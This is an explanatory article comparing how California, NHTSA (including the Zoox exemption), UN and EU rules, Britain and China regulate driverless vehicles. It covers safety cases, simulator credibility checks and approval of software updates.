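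The mileage is useful mainly for catching incompetent policies. If nobody gets hurt in 50,000 miles, the 3/*r* rule shows only that the policy has fewer than 60 injury crashes per million miles, and that limit is about 40 times the human rate in the insurance institute's study. Almost all the evidence that a policy is as safe as a human driver therefore has to come from the safety case.

Companies must also report every takeover that a system failure made necessary, "irrespective of the results of simulations" of what would have happened without the takeover. This is a sensible precaution because a flawed simulator can make a necessary takeover look unnecessary.

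California does fairly little to secure local consent. A company must tell local authorities where and when it will test without a driver, but it doesn't need their agreement. Once something goes wrong, the state can shrink a fleet, restrict its hours or area, or make the company put a person back in the car. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, it can suspend a deployment permit immediately if a company has misrepresented safety information. Deployed cars must also store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. In the Cruise crash, the dragging came after the collision, so a recording that stopped at the impact would have missed it.

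### Federal rules and the Zoox exemption

NHTSA doesn't license driving software. Carmakers certify for themselves that each vehicle meets the federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. The invented company's ordinary car meets them, so the company needs no federal permission, and whether it can start next week depends on the state. Once the car is driving on public roads, the company must report serious crashes to NHTSA within five days, and the agency can investigate and press for a recall, but by then the public has already been exposed to the policy.

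Zoox needed permission from NHTSA because its robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals. An earlier demonstration exemption did not let it charge fares. NHTSA (2026) granted an exemption from parts of eight standards, in force from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. This lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. It had 105 at the time, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). In August it could charge passengers only in Las Vegas, InsideEVs reported.

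To get the exemption, Zoox had to show that its vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. But the eight standards cover parts such as wipers, mirrors, brakes and window glass, so a car could meet all of them even if its software never stopped for pedestrians. About two weeks before the exemption took effect, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026) acknowledged a Zoox recall for a fault that testing against those standards would not have revealed.

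NHTSA dealt with this by attaching conditions to Zoox's exemption. Zoox starts under a limited "operational authorization" and can ask for a wider one as its software matures. *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, from the law firm Baker Donelson, describes this approach as mirroring how such systems develop. Zoox must also report crashes and inappropriate stops, and NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it finds major safety problems (Carrier Management, 2026).

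These terms are reasonable, but they apply to Zoox because its vehicle has no steering wheel. A company that put the same software into a car with ordinary controls would not have to meet them, although a pedestrian would face the same risk from either vehicle. NHTSA acknowledges in the ruling how limited its authority over automated vehicles is, and Axios interprets this as encouragement for Tesla to skip the process altogether.

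NHTSA has begun to develop national standards for how well automated vehicles drive. By law, its standards must be objective, so a test should give the same result whoever runs it. That is easy for braking distance and much harder for driving, because a developer can train a policy to pass a fixed set of scenes. Varying the scenes would prevent this, but the agency would then have to show that each version is equally difficult.

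In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) wants the standards to cover exceptional situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. He notes that NHTSA warned in July of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers, which crash statistics don't capture. He also proposes a plain-language document explaining how the cars behave around cyclists, school buses and blocked lanes. People on the street still couldn't opt out of a test, but they would at least know what to expect from the cars.

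### The European and UN rules, and how to check a simulator

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for automated driving that differ in approach from American equipment standards. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative said the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests. This suits learned policies, which can pass a short list of tests and still fail elsewhere. It also makes approval depend more on the skill of the people who read the safety case.

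The forum adopted two texts. One is a regulation for countries that recognize each other's vehicle approvals, including EU members, Britain and Japan. A new regulation of this kind cannot take effect until at least six months after formal notification, so this one could not apply before the last days of December 2026. The other is a global technical regulation, a model that countries such as the United States, China and Canada would have to write into their own law. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) reports support from carmakers in all three countries.

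The invented company would fail under either text. The proposal for the global text, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), combines virtual, track and real-world testing, so good results in simulation can't replace track or real-world tests. UN News (2026) adds that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

The EU has had such criteria since 2022, in its Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles. An approval authority that receives simulated evidence has to consider five properties of the simulator:

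- capability, meaning what it can model and what it leaves out;
- accuracy, or how closely its results match measurements;
- correctness of its code and data;
- usability, including the training of the staff who run it;
- fitness for purpose, meaning whether it suits this driving system and its operational design domain.

For example, a developer might want to use simulated emergency stops as evidence. It could make 50 real stops on a dry track, repeat them in the simulator, and show that the stopping distances agree to within a limit set beforehand. The authority could then give some weight to simulated stops on dry roads at similar speeds, but not on ice. Waabi's realism score would be evidence of the simulator's accuracy, but it wouldn't show whether the simulator is fit for testing a rare event such as a tyre blowout.

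The EU regulation also suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 40 kilometres an hour, that is one death in 400 million kilometres, and no developer could drive far enough before approval to confirm that rate. The authority therefore has to rely on the safety case and its own tests, and the developer must keep reporting after the cars are in use.

California has no comparable test of simulators. Its deployment rules let a company that wants to expand, for instance to a new city, use "virtual simulation" alongside road tests to support its updated safety case. The DMV's reviewers and any experts they consult decide whether the simulator is good enough. A draft UN guidance document from May 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes frameworks for judging credibility, and the DMV could borrow from them without waiting for new federal law.

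### Britain and China

Britain allows road tests without a special permit as long as a safety driver or operator is ready to take control, even from outside the vehicle. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created pilot permits for passenger services with nobody in that role. Ministers decide on each application after consulting the emergency services and traffic authorities. If the service resembles a taxi, the local licensing authority must also consent, so London, unlike San Francisco, can refuse it. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the new UN rules to help make deployment possible in Britain as well.

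The Act sets no minimum mileage for a pilot and no test for simulators. Officials would probably reject a policy that had never driven on a real road, but the Act doesn't require them to.

The government planned to bring the rest of the Act into force in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, authorized vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver in RAND's model. The Act also makes it a crime for an authorized company to withhold safety information or give false information, which would have given Cruise's staff a strong reason to mention the dragging aloud.

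Under China's 2021 national rules for road tests, a company tests first on a closed course and then on public roads with a safety driver. Before it can carry passengers or goods in a demonstration, it must complete 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of road testing in the same area, without a traffic violation or a crash for which it was responsible. The invented company could not meet this requirement by next week, but it might by next month. A thousand kilometres is about one eightieth of the distance California requires before a driverless test.

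Chinese cities remove the safety driver in steps. The transport ministry's 2023 guidance allows fully automated taxis to rely on remote safety staff if the city government agrees, with at least one person for every three vehicles. A separate national pilot for vehicles that carmakers want to sell requires tests in simulation, on closed courses and on roads. The first two models approved under it, in December 2025, still need a person in the driver's seat to take over when prompted.

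### What happens after an update

All these rules, except perhaps China's, are stricter about a company's first version than about later ones. In California, a company needs approval to add a road type, a new area or a different vehicle model, to change its operating hours, or to raise its top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, but the state doesn't list software updates among these changes. For most of the listed changes to a deployed car, the company must also drive another 25,000 test miles.

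The invented company could therefore get through all three stages with one policy and then replace it with another that had trained and passed only in simulation. The DMV can suspend a company that deploys functions it didn't disclose, or whose cars pose an unreasonable risk, but it might learn of the replacement only after a crash. Even an ordinary update can cause trouble, as one did when Waymo's cars began to drive around stopped school buses.

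A separate UN regulation covers software updates to vehicles approved in Europe. The carmaker keeps a record of each version and decides whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the carmaker must apply again. This works well for a feature such as a speed limiter, which engineers can change without altering the rest of the software. But retraining a learned policy to fix its behaviour at one junction can change its behaviour at every other junction, so it is hard to tell which approved features the update has not affected. China's industry ministry avoids this judgement by requiring approval before a carmaker adds or updates automated driving functions remotely.

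Requiring prior approval also delays repairs. Waymo took eight weeks from the first known school bus violation to finish installing its fix, and a slow regulator could have added to that. The rules could instead allow urgent repairs immediately but require a company that retrains its whole policy to repeat the 50,000 miles with safety drivers. A fleet of 100 cars, each covering 100 miles a day, would finish in five days, while a start-up with ten cars would need 50 days at the same rate. Zoox would have to use a different vehicle, because its own has no pedals for a safety driver.
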